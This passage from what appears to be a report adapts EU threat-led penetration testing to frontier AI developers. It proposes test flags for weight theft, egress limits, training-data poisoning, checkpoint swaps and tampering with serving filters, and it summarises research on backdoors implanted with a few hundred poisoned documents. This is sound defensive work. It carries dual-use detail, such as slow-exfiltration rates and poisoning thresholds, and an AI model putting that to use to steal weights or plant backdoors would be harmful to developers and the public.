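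Applying the broader definition to the assets described earlier gives four proposed functions, though a real developer might divide its work differently.

*Keeping control of the weights* covers storing, copying, moving and deleting them, and deciding who or what may use them. This function is critical mainly because of what a thief could do with a copy. It includes the weights of old and unlaunched models, but not weights the developer has published.

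Control of the weights can be listed as a function because someone has to do this work every day. Listing it is therefore different from the mistake of listing "IT service availability", although it also sounds like a property that other activities ought to have. Some financial firms do little besides similar work. Central securities depositories, for example, keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds, and the European Commission normally requires them to undergo threat-led tests. The comparison is imperfect because a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy.

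A developer could instead treat weights as an asset within the training and serving functions. That would shorten the list, but each team might assume that the other was responsible for copies of the weights held between training and serving. A separate function also makes omissions easier to see, because the authority would have to note in its attestation that a test had skipped it.

*Training models* includes preparing the data, running the cluster, and later teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Stopping this work would be expensive. Corrupting it could be worse, because the developer might release the damaged model and harm everyone who used it. The attack might hurt the customers of the developer's customers months later.

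*Serving models* comes closest to a bank's critical functions. An outage would hurt the businesses that depend on the model, and an attacker who switched off the filters could help other people misuse it. The serving systems may also hold users' conversations, which can include medical questions, company plans and things people wouldn't tell their friends. Someone could attack these systems to steal the conversations, with no interest in the model's weights.

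*Research* covers experiments, the development of new methods, and the evaluations that researchers run before a launch. It has the weakest case of the four for being called critical when judged only by what would happen if it stopped. The risk of theft strengthens the case, because a rival could use a stolen method in many future models. How much this would harm outsiders depends on the thief. Theft by a competitor with good safeguards would mostly reduce the developer's profits, while a hostile government might use the method to build better weapons.

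An attacker could also corrupt research. Changing the results of a safety evaluation could make a dangerous model look harmless, and managers might then launch it without the safeguards it needed. A developer that thinks of research only as a collection of secrets could easily overlook this risk.

These functions overlap. For example, researchers and training engineers may use the same cluster, and the developer would then list that cluster under both functions. A developer might have other critical functions, such as billing, that it would have to list even if the test left them out.

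### Adapting the seven EU criteria

None of the European Commission's seven criteria for choosing among critical functions has to go completely, though several need new wording.

The first is about a function's importance to financial stability, nationally and across the EU. An AI version would replace financial stability with public safety, and could use the four risks in the EU's code as a guide. It should also drop the geographical limit, because someone who stole a model's weights in California could use them in any country with enough computers.

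The criterion of importance to day-to-day business can stay unchanged, but a low score on it shouldn't count against a function. The unlaunched model on research storage earns nothing today, and customers don't know it exists. A developer that gave this criterion much weight would always choose serving, because an outage there causes complaints within minutes.

The developer needs to assess the third criterion, exchangeability, separately for customers and thieves. Serving is somewhat less critical if another company's model could do the same job for customers during an outage, although a business that has built its software around one model may need weeks to switch. Control of the weights is more critical if a thief couldn't get an equally good model without stealing one. Both can be true of the same model, because customers can rent a rival's model that a thief can't download.

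The criterion of interconnectedness with other functions applies unchanged to an AI developer and probably matters more than in a bank. Research shapes training, training produces weights, and serving runs them. Developers also use their own models to help build new ones, so an attacker who took control of a model that engineers use for programming might reach the training code through it.

For location, a developer should ask which countries a function operates in, and also where each copy of the weights is and who can physically get to it. A developer might run research from one office while keeping copies in data centres on three continents, some owned by other companies. The countries involved might have different laws on which test attacks are allowed.

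The sixth criterion is how far other firms in the sector depend on the function. For AI, this should include firms across the economy, because hospitals, banks and software companies might all rely on the same model. In finance, the EU's DORA regulation already defines "concentration risk" as dependence on one supplier, or several related ones, whose failure could endanger a firm's critical functions or even the EU's financial stability.

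This dependence could bring an AI developer into a financial test before anyone designs a test for AI. Firms that use the same technology supplier can sometimes run a pooled test, and the European Commission requires at least one scenario in it to include the supplier's systems that support the firms' critical functions. If several banks used one developer's model to screen payments, a pooled test might include the servers that run the model. But the test would focus on keeping the banks' payments working, so the developer's research and unlaunched models would probably stay out of scope.

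The last criterion, any available threat intelligence about the function, applies easily to AI developers, and some of the intelligence may already exist. According to Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's six members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. An intelligence provider would still have to ask for it, and might have much less to work with than in banking, where attackers have been stealing money for decades. A shortage of known attacks on training clusters would be a poor reason to leave training out of the test, since it could mean either that nobody has tried or that attacks went unnoticed.

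## Setting flags for model weights

A developer may keep a dozen copies of a model's weights, and a thief needs to steal only one of them. RAND warns that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still have its weights stolen if a less secure copy exists. The scope for this function therefore begins with a list of the places where copies are kept.

### Where the copies are

Model weights get copied a lot because many teams need them. At SL2, RAND requires weights to be kept on servers and off laptops, but accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies on other servers. The developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights may be stored only in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't freely make more copies.

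Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. It also lists employees' laptops and phones, cloud services and business partners as concerns.

The table lists the places named in these sources, along with the systems and people each one probably depends on. Every place also depends on the identity system, which controls who can log in as whom, and on the key management system, which holds the keys that decrypt the weights. The administrators of those two systems have power over every copy of the weights.

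| Place | Other supporting systems | People who run them |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage | Storage servers; software that saves checkpoints during training | Storage administrators, training engineers |
| Training machines | Software that assigns work to machines and loads checkpoints | Cluster administrators, training engineers |
| Research and evaluation servers | Tools for inspecting and modifying models | Researchers and the engineers who support them |
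| Serving machines | Software that sends out new models; the gateway that returns answers | Reliability engineers, release managers |
| Backups | Backup software; a second site or stored drives | Backup administrators, couriers |
| Cloud partners' machines | The partner's own login, storage and deployment systems | The partner's administrators and data-centre staff |
| Staff devices | Device management; saved logins | IT support, the employee |

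The table includes staff devices mainly because attackers could get in through them. Neither source reports that developers now keep weights on laptops, and Anthropic treats a compromised laptop as a first step towards the systems that hold the weights. The testers may use these devices as a route even if the scope document doesn't list them as targets. The developer could treat the identity system the same way. But if it lists the identity system as a target, that system needs its own flag under the ECB's rule of at least one flag per system.

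Copies of the weights held by cloud partners are harder to test, because the testers need the partner's permission. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent protections, including penetration testing and approval controls for deploying models. If a partner refuses to take part in a covert test, the developer can rely only on the contract and the partner's own test reports. The scope document should then state that the testers did not attack that copy.

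### Three flags

Nobody appears to have published flags for a developer's weights, so the three in the next table are proposals. They have some precedents. RAND expects a developer at SL4 to make automated and manual attempts to extract its own weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also requires "exfiltration tests", meaning attempts to get protected data out. This standard is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI developers. It leaves each organisation to decide how often to run the tests and what counts as success.

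| Flag | System | Capture condition |
|---|---|---|
| Storage flag | Any store that holds weights | The testers report a secret string from a marker file that has the same protection as the weights |
| Key flag | Key management system | The system releases a dummy key, or decrypts something with it, for a person or machine it should have refused |
| Transfer flag | Network boundary around the weights | A dummy file of an agreed size arrives intact on the testers' own server |

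All three concern confidentiality. An attacker who altered a checkpoint would damage its integrity, which needs a different flag on the training cluster.

A thief usually has to obtain the encrypted weights, obtain the key needed to decrypt them, and get the weights out of the company's network. A separate flag for each step shows which defences failed and lets the test continue when the testers get stuck. If they never reach the storage, the control team can place them beside the dummy file as a leg-up and let them attempt the transfer. They still have to move the file across the network boundary to capture the transfer flag.

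Seeing the marker's file name isn't enough to capture the storage flag, because some systems let many people see the names of files that only a few can open. The condition for the key flag has to mention decryption, because some key management systems never release a key but decrypt data on request, which may be just as useful to a thief.

The transfer flag has to specify which boundary the weights must cross. If a developer rents machines from a cloud company, someone could copy the developer's weights to another customer's account in the same building. The weights would then have left the developer's control without crossing the building's internet connection, so a flag defined only by that connection would not cover the theft.

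### Showing capture without risking the weights

Nobody should move real weights to show that they can be stolen. The testers' own server might be less secure than the developer's, and a mistake there would cause the theft the test was meant to prevent. At least three other kinds of evidence are safer.

The safest flag is a *witnessed access right*. The testers log in with the access they have gained and open the page that lists the account's permissions while a member of the control team watches. If the account may read or copy the weights, they stop. This proves that the permission exists, which may be enough for a partner's system where nobody wants to risk an accident. But it doesn't prove that the testers could have taken the weights, because a second check might have blocked the copy or an alarm might have brought the security team within minutes.

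A *planted marker* is a small file containing a random string that only the control team knows. If the testers report the string, they must have read the file or got the string from someone who had. This is stronger evidence of access than a screen showing that they have permission, and it is quick to check. But retrieving a few bytes doesn't show whether the testers could also extract a terabyte of weights.

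The control team should put a different string in each place so it knows which copy the testers reached. It can't put one in a copy that nobody knows about, such as one on a contractor's forgotten server, so the storage flag should also count as reached if the testers find an unregistered copy and the control team confirms what it is. The testers would report the copy's location immediately and leave the copy untouched.

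Planting the marker may be difficult because, on a well-run system, one person can't add a file to weight storage without a colleague's approval, and every colleague who learns the reason makes the test less secret. A control team could include a storage administrator from the start, or present the marker as part of routine backup checks. It should also compare the marker's permissions with those of the real weights. If many employees can open the marker's folder, finding the marker is only weak evidence that an attacker could reach the weights.

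Many companies already plant decoys, known as honeypots, to alert them to attackers, and Anthropic lists honeypots among its defences. A marker should instead behave like the real weights. If testers open a honeypot by mistake, the defenders have detected them and they have not captured the storage flag.

The third kind of evidence is a *dummy file* about as large as the weights. The testers try to move it out, which shows whether a large amount of data can leave and whether anyone notices. It doesn't show that they could have read the real weights, which the storage flag is meant to show.

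The dummy's contents also matter. A terabyte of zeros compresses to almost nothing, so the testers could send it in seconds without showing that they could steal real weights. Random data avoids this problem, but monitoring software that recognises model files might ignore it. The best dummy may be a large model whose weights are already public, because the files are real weights and losing them harms nobody. The control team should also enter the dummy in the company's register of protected models. Otherwise, an alarm tied to the register would not go off, and the test would make theft look easier than it is.

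A more ambitious test would put the secret string inside the dummy file and encrypt the file with the dummy key. The testers would have to find the file, get the key released, move the file out and read the string. This would demonstrate a theft most convincingly, but the developer might learn less from it. If the testers failed to get the key, the control team would have to decide whether to let them try the transfer anyway.

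### Testing who can reach the weights

Developers can protect weights by giving fewer people access to them. At SL3, RAND suggests limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 who can work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some experts it consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless access falls to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The storage flag could give a developer some evidence about whether its own limits work. If testers who start with an ordinary employee's login reach the marker, keeping the list of authorised people short hasn't kept others out.

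The storage flag can also test whether the developer has found all its copies of the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends detecting and correcting improper storage, and limiting the software that uses a model to a narrow interface. If testers find an unregistered copy, the search for improper storage missed it.

Narrow interfaces are harder to test. At SL3, even authorised users can't read the weights directly and must use software that accepts a question or other input and returns a limited result. RAND notes that software which never copies the weights may still reveal them gradually if someone can run it often enough. A marker file is unsuitable evidence here because the interface may be unable to open ordinary files. The control team could instead load a small dummy model whose weights contain a known sequence of numbers, and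 count the flag as reached if the testers report the sequence. RAND also warns that much existing software for debugging and studying models needs full access to the weights, so a developer may have exceptions that its policy doesn't mention.

The most important flag tests the approval process for access to weights. Anthropic requires an employee who needs access to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires after a limited time. If the testers get access with one stolen account, this two-party control has failed. If a real colleague instead approves a plausible request from them, the software worked as designed and the colleague made a mistake. The log should record which of these happened, since better software may not prevent the colleague's mistake. The approver must not know about the test.

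Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter rules for models that need SL5 protection. Two people would have to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The machines that hold the weights would run only software the developer had tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers couldn't write and run code on them interactively. The keys would be in a protected part of each AI chip that the host computer couldn't read.

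The chips would also use *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of a machine's identity and the software it started with. In a separate paper on confidential inference, Anthropic also lists attestation and limits on operators' access among the guarantees a provider can give. A key flag could count as reached if the key went to a machine that should have failed the attestation check, but this would only make sense for a developer that has installed attestation. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's commercial chips still fall short of their requirements.

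A developer should also compare the attackers it plans to simulate with those its defences were built to stop. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections against criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to systems that process weights. It excluded state hackers who target the company specifically and employees who have such access or can request it. A tester who starts with a researcher's permissions might therefore be simulating an attacker the protections were not designed to stop. The scenario would still be worth running, but managers should know about this mismatch before they read the result.

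### Testing limits on outgoing traffic

The transfer flag mainly tests *egress limits*, which restrict how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Egress limits are therefore useful even against attack methods nobody has foreseen.

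Limiting egress is difficult because a model has to send something out to be useful. The limits depend on weights being far larger than the text users need. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text also compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could set tighter limits than it might expect. The paper suggests that the most capable models could be limited to answering very short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

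*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) proposes a less drastic limit: a connection fast enough for regular backups, but slow enough that the developer could detect and stop a theft before it finished. With this limit, the transfer flag has to measure how quickly the defenders respond, because an alert after the file has arrived is too late to stop the theft.

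RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output. Some called it an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive. A threat-led test can help show whether the limit works, at least at one company. It can't measure disruption well, and the researchers who work under the limit would know more about that.

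In 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, and said that introducing them had already forced it to learn how data leaves its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites the company as using such limits for strong guarantees, which seems overstated because Anthropic itself called the control experimental.

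*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule for serving machines. Every message that leaves must match a request that came in, so an intruder inside can't send data unprompted. A test of this rule has to start with the dummy file on a serving machine, because a transfer from backup storage wouldn't test the rule, even if the file were the same size.

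Thiergart and colleagues propose the most demanding design. They would put weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each at a single site. Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, so that even an intruder who controlled the software couldn't raise the limit. Anything too large for the cap would travel on encrypted drives. The enclaves would be part of a larger network with no outside connections.

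A developer with this design would need two transfer flags, one for leaving the enclave and another for leaving the larger network. The test would also need to cover the encrypted drives, perhaps by placing a dummy drive in the normal delivery process, because a hardware cap on network traffic doesn't protect drives that are physically transported.

The design is for models that a company develops and uses internally, and the protected network has no systems open to the public. A developer that also sells access to the same model needs serving machines with outside connections. RAND makes a similar exception at SL5, where it calls for weights to be completely isolated "except for production use". If a developer can set only one transfer flag, the serving machines are probably the best place for it, because they have to exchange data with outside users constantly.

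None of this stops someone from learning about a model through its ordinary answers. Google DeepMind cites research in which an outsider recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time. The transfer flag doesn't cover this, because no file leaves the developer's systems.

### How large a file to move

The weights of a hypothetical model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s) would move them in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours.

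But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND says models still work decently at four bits per parameter, and that part of a model might be dangerous too. It advises developers to assume the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter is feasible if the thief can retrain the model to repair the damage. The table shows how much difference this makes.

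| Copy of the model | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Steady rate over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 1.2 Mbit/s |
| Four bits per parameter | 525 GB | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 0.58 Mbit/s |
| One bit per parameter | 131 GB | 18 minutes | 2.9 hours | 0.14 Mbit/s |
| RAND's tenfold reduction | 105 GB | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 0.12 Mbit/s |

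A dummy file of 1.05 terabytes could therefore give false comfort. If the defenders stop the transfer after 200 gigabytes, the testers miss their flag, but a real thief might already have everything they need. It would be better to set the flag at 105 gigabytes, let the testers continue past it if nobody stops them, and record how much data got out.

Full transfer of the agreed file is a sensible capture condition if it takes about a day or less. At 100 Mbit/s, even the largest file in the table would transfer within about a day. The test would then show whether the night shift noticed the transfer, which a marker or witnessed permission could not show. The control team should first check that the transfer won't slow the service for customers, and agree on how to stop the transfer if needed.

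The slowest theft in the table is harder to imitate. A steady 1.2 Mbit/s is much less than one high-definition film stream uses, so it might go unnoticed among a company's normal traffic. But at that rate the transfer would take all twelve weeks of the attack phase, and the testers need some of that time to get in. If they reached the weights at the end of week eight, they would have to send about 3.5 Mbit/s to finish in time.

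A sample makes more sense here. The testers could send one per cent of the file at the slow rate, which would take about 20 hours. If nobody noticed, the control team could estimate how long the rest would take. This is weaker evidence than a full transfer, because some defences add up traffic over weeks, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend doing alongside their hardware cap. Such a defence might miss 10 gigabytes and still catch the full terabyte, so the report should describe the result as a successful sample.

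Requiring testers to transfer the full weights file makes no sense where a strict cap on outbound data is already in place. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example for a server on which authorised users can run their own code. At that rate, the full file would take about 300 years to transfer, and RAND's reduced version about 30. The testers would miss the flag because the attack phase ended, and the developer wouldn't learn whether the cap could be beaten. The flag should instead count as captured when the testers exceed the cap by a clear margin, for example by getting 4 megabytes out in an hour.

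The developer should also check how much data its limits allow out in total. RAND's other example gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output per month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need almost nine years to take out 105 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could do it in just over two months without exceeding any quota. An attacker with one stolen login couldn't do this, but one who controlled the identity system might be able to use every account. The control team could test that by witnessing the access rights, without sending any data.

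Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet chosen a number for their cap, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attackers. Until a developer sets its own cap, the control team can't say how much data would exceed it.

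## Setting flags for training clusters and inference serving

Training clusters and inference serving need integrity and availability flags too. Besides copying a model's weights, an intruder on these machines could change what the model learns or stop it from running, and the flags for weights wouldn't show whether either was possible. Serving also needs its own confidentiality flag, because customers' conversations pass through it.

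Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They think developers can detect sabotage fairly easily by measuring a model's abilities, but a subverted model could do well on the same measurements. In their hypothetical example, a coding model writes normal software for most people but adds subtle security holes when it recognises American code.

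### From the data store to the checkpoint

A developer gathers text from the web and elsewhere, filters it, and puts it in a data store. Engineers write code that controls which data the machines read and how the weights change in response. The job scheduler, a program that shares out the cluster's machines, starts the training run. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, and if a machine breaks, it restarts from the latest one. This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

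An intruder could interfere at any of these steps. Someone who can write to the data store after the filtering step can add unfiltered documents. Someone who can change the code can make the run skip the safety examples. An intruder who controls the scheduler can stop the run or start it with different code. An intruder who can write to checkpoint storage can ignore all the earlier steps and replace the model with one trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "model swap attack".

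They recommend storing the data where nobody can overwrite it and requiring several people to approve any change. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate staging area until software and a human reviewer have checked it. They treat poisoned training data as malicious code, and want developers to record which version of the detection software checked each piece of data so they can recheck it later. They admit that the best available detection can't stop sophisticated attackers.

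*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. The allegation comes from a Chinese news source cited by Reuters, and few details are public. If it is accurate, a junior employee had enough access to sabotage training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

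### How little data an attacker has to change

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents through the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

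A hundred altered documents weren't enough to poison the models, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. In the largest model's training data, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The same number was enough even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This contradicts the assumption in earlier research that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

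Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. They taught one model to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of altered examples whether the training data included 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is fairly simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complicated, such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In their related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

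*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through post-training. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from altered documents. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

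The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The table shows the results after post-training for the more effective of the two kinds of altered document they tried.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
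| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts the best of 32 tries, which makes sense for an attacker whose trigger will come up repeatedly, but it isn't the chance of any single response going wrong. Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

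An altered share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, and the backdoor in the largest model still sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens, though they trained only one model at each of these lower rates. Success rose with model size, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. Banerjee and Aarne go too far in taking the 250-document result to suggest that a few samples can poison a model of any size.

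The evidence is still strong enough to show why write access matters. An outsider who posts altered documents on the web has to get them past the developer's filter. If the filter caught 99.9% of them, the outsider would need to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. An intruder who could write to the data store after filtering would need only 250. Researchers have already shown that altered data can change a model, so a threat-led test only has to show whether an intruder could alter the developer's data.

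### What testers may not do

Article 7(1)(i) of the European Commission's regulation lists five things that testers must not do:

- destroy equipment without authorisation
- modify information or computer systems in an uncontrolled way
- intentionally compromise the continuity of a critical function
- add systems that are out of scope without authorisation
- disclose the test results without authorisation.

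This is awkward because the same regulation requires tests on live systems and a scenario in which an attacker compromises availability. The wording restricts availability flags more than integrity flags. The ban on "uncontrolled" modification implies that testers may make controlled changes. The ban on compromising continuity has no such qualification, so testers apparently couldn't shut down a critical function even if everyone agreed. They can still show that they could cause an outage, as in the ECB's payments example.

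The regulation doesn't bind AI developers, but they would have good reasons to adopt similar limits. The regulation also doesn't define a controlled modification. In a sensible version, the control team would approve the exact change in advance, the testers would apply it to a named file at an agreed time, and someone would be ready to undo it.

Changes to training data are harder to undo than changes to a bank's records. A bank can restore an altered record from a backup, but deleting an altered document doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there. On a cluster that costs $5 million a day, losing a week would cost $35 million. So the testers should never change anything that a valuable run will use.

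Defenders can cause damage too, and the Commission requires the control team to plan for this. An engineer who finds a strange file in the training data might reasonably stop the run, so decisions to stop a run should reach the control team first, as security alerts do.

### Three flags for training

There seem to be no published flags for sabotage of a training cluster or a serving system, so the six proposed here are new. The closest thing to a precedent is Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation that the US government organise exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models.

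| Flag | System | Kind of damage | Capture condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flag | Store of filtered training data | Integrity | The testers save an inert marker file beside the data, where no run will read it |
| Checkpoint flag | Checkpoint storage and the software that loads checkpoints | Integrity | A small decoy run restarts from a checkpoint that the testers swapped in |
| Halt flag | Job scheduler and checkpoint storage | Availability | The testers cancel a decoy run and delete all its checkpoints, including backups |

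As with the weights, the marker for the *data flag* needs the same protection as the real data. The marker proves that the testers could write to the store, but a later check might have rejected an altered file. Many checks use a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. To test these checks, the control team could create a dummy dataset that no run uses, include it in the normal checks, and ask the testers to change one agreed word. This takes more work and may require telling another engineer about the test.

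A second marker should go in the store for post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less carefully because they worry more about poisoned data from the public internet. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to change it. A threat-led test is a good way to find out whether an intruder could get that access.

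Testers can also show that they could have changed the training code by adding a pre-approved comment to it. Comments are notes for engineers that programs ignore, so adding one doesn't affect the run. If testers can add a comment to the data-selection code without a genuine review, they could probably have changed which data it selects. A developer that lists its code repository as a supporting system could use this as the repository's flag.

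The *checkpoint flag* needs a decoy run because swapping a checkpoint only matters if the training software loads the replacement. The control team trains a small, worthless model on the live cluster, with the same storage, permissions and checks as a major run. It gives the testers a replacement checkpoint that is identical except for a label, waits for them to swap it in, and restarts the decoy run. If the run loads the replacement, the testers have captured the flag.

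A crude swap on a real run would probably attract attention. Banerjee and Aarne note that random changes to the weights cause a sudden jump in the model's error, which developers record at each checkpoint. A carefully made substitute might cause no jump. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographic signatures for checkpoints, which would let the software reject a file that the run hadn't saved. Between checkpoints the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Engineers watch a major run closely but may ignore a small decoy, so an unnoticed swap in the decoy is weak evidence that they would miss one in the company's most important model.

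The *halt flag* includes deleting checkpoints because cancelling a run alone does limited harm. If a cluster costs $5 million a day and saves a checkpoint every hour, one cancellation wastes at most about $210,000 of work, plus restart time. An intruder who also deleted every checkpoint sixty days into the run would destroy $300 million of work.

Researchers can often cancel their own jobs, so the decoy should belong to the same account as the main run and have the same priority. The testers should then open the main run's controls while a member of the control team watches, and confirm that they could have cancelled that run too, but they must not cancel it.

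These flags suit different attackers. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals have little reason to tamper with a model, because stealing it or demanding a ransom would pay better. They consider states the most likely to tamper with one, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. The data and checkpoint flags therefore belong in a scenario about a hostile state or a disloyal engineer, while the halt flag would also suit a gang that wants a ransom.

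### Three flags for serving

When a developer approves a finished model, release software copies it to the serving machines. A gateway receives each customer's request and adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Filters check the request and the answer, and the conversation may end up in a log.

| Flag | System | Kind of damage | Capture condition |
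|---|---|---|---|
| Model flag | Release software and serving machines | Integrity | A serving machine without customers loads a harmless copy of the model that hasn't gone through the release process |
| Safeguard flag | Filters and their settings | Integrity | The testers change a setting, and a harmless phrase that the filters should block gets through on a dummy account |
| Traffic flag | Gateway and conversation logs | Confidentiality | The testers report a secret string from a dummy customer's conversation |

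For the *model flag*, the control team prepares a copy that gives the same answers as the approved model but has a different label, so customers would notice nothing if it reached them by accident. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release, that an independent person confirms the model matches an approved checkpoint, and that the developer regularly compares the hashes of the models it is serving with reference hashes. The new label should make those comparisons fail if the hash covers the part of the file that contains the label.

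An attacker could also replace the system prompt without changing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, and a hash of the weights wouldn't reveal it. The control team can include this attack by letting the testers add an agreed, harmless sentence to the system prompt for a dummy account.

The *safeguard flag* requires the testers to change the filters or get around them from inside. Using a prompt to get a dangerous answer from the model doesn't count, because that tests the model's behaviour. The control team can add a few nonsense words to the filter's list as the blocked phrase, so nobody has to produce a real recipe for a weapon.

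Limiting the change to one account protects customers but weakens the evidence. The developer may already let some accounts skip the filters, for example so its researchers can study the unfiltered model. If the testers exempt their dummy account in the same way, they show only that an attacker could misuse the model personally, not that an attacker could switch off the safeguards for everyone. The control team should check separately whether the testers' access includes permission to do that.

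For the *traffic flag*, the dummy customer's conversation must take the same path as everyone else's and stay in the same logs. The testers should know the dummy account's number, since otherwise they might read thousands of private conversations to find the string. This makes their task slightly easier, but a real spy would often know which customer to look for. If the testers still see other conversations, the Commission's rules would require them to store that data securely and dispose of it afterwards.

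### Live systems, replicas and witnessed access

Most of these capture conditions involve a harmless change to a live system. Testers could instead attack a replica built for the test, or have a witness confirm their access rights, as with the weights.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change on the live system | Whether the real permissions, checks and staff would stop an intruder | How much damage a harmful change would do, or how long recovery would take |
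| Attack on a replica | The full damage and the recovery | Whether an intruder could reach the real system, or how unsuspecting staff would react |
| Witnessed access right | Whether the intruder's account has permission | Whether a later check or an alert colleague would stop the intruder |

Replicas leave out mistakes that nobody knows about. Suppose that two years ago an engineer gave a contractor permission to change checkpoints and forgot to remove it. A replica built from the company's official settings wouldn't include that permission, but a real intruder could use it. A large training cluster is also too expensive to copy in full, so a replica would be much smaller and might recover faster.

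But a replica lets testers run attacks they could never run on the real cluster. They could delete every checkpoint and backup, then time how long the engineers took to restart a run. They could also alter the data and train a small model on it, although this would cost more and probably add little to what Hu and colleagues have shown.

The Commission requires testing on live systems, so a replica couldn't replace the main test. A developer could use one afterwards, during purple teaming, to practise recovery. If the live test becomes too risky, the Commission allows testers and defenders to work together as a last resort, with the authority's approval. For example, they might check whether the software rejects an unsigned checkpoint. They would learn whether that check works, but not whether the defenders would have caught the intruder without being warned.

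The decoy run is a compromise between a live system and a replica. It uses the real cluster, permissions and software, but the model it trains is worthless. Witnessed access is best kept for actions too dangerous even to imitate, such as cancelling the main run or switching off every customer's safeguards.

### Systems that a cloud company runs

An AI developer that rents its cluster may run its own job scheduler on machines that a cloud company controls. The scope document should then list the scheduler and the cloud company's control software separately, because an intruder could halt a run through either one. The rental contract may require the cloud company's consent to attack the scheduler as well as the control software.

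The same applies if the cloud company sells access to the developer's model through its own service. Its gateway and logs then hold those customers' conversations, so the developer can't authorise a traffic flag there on its own. The bans on destroying equipment and on uncontrolled modification also protect the provider's property. Asking the provider for consent could reveal the test, but the Commission lets a provider's staff join the control team, so one or two people at the cloud company could approve the test without telling the colleagues who defend its systems.

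### Does an outage deserve a flag?

None of the three serving flags involves taking the service offline. The halt flag alone would satisfy a rule that requires one availability scenario, so a developer could leave serving outages out of the test, though people disagree about whether it should.

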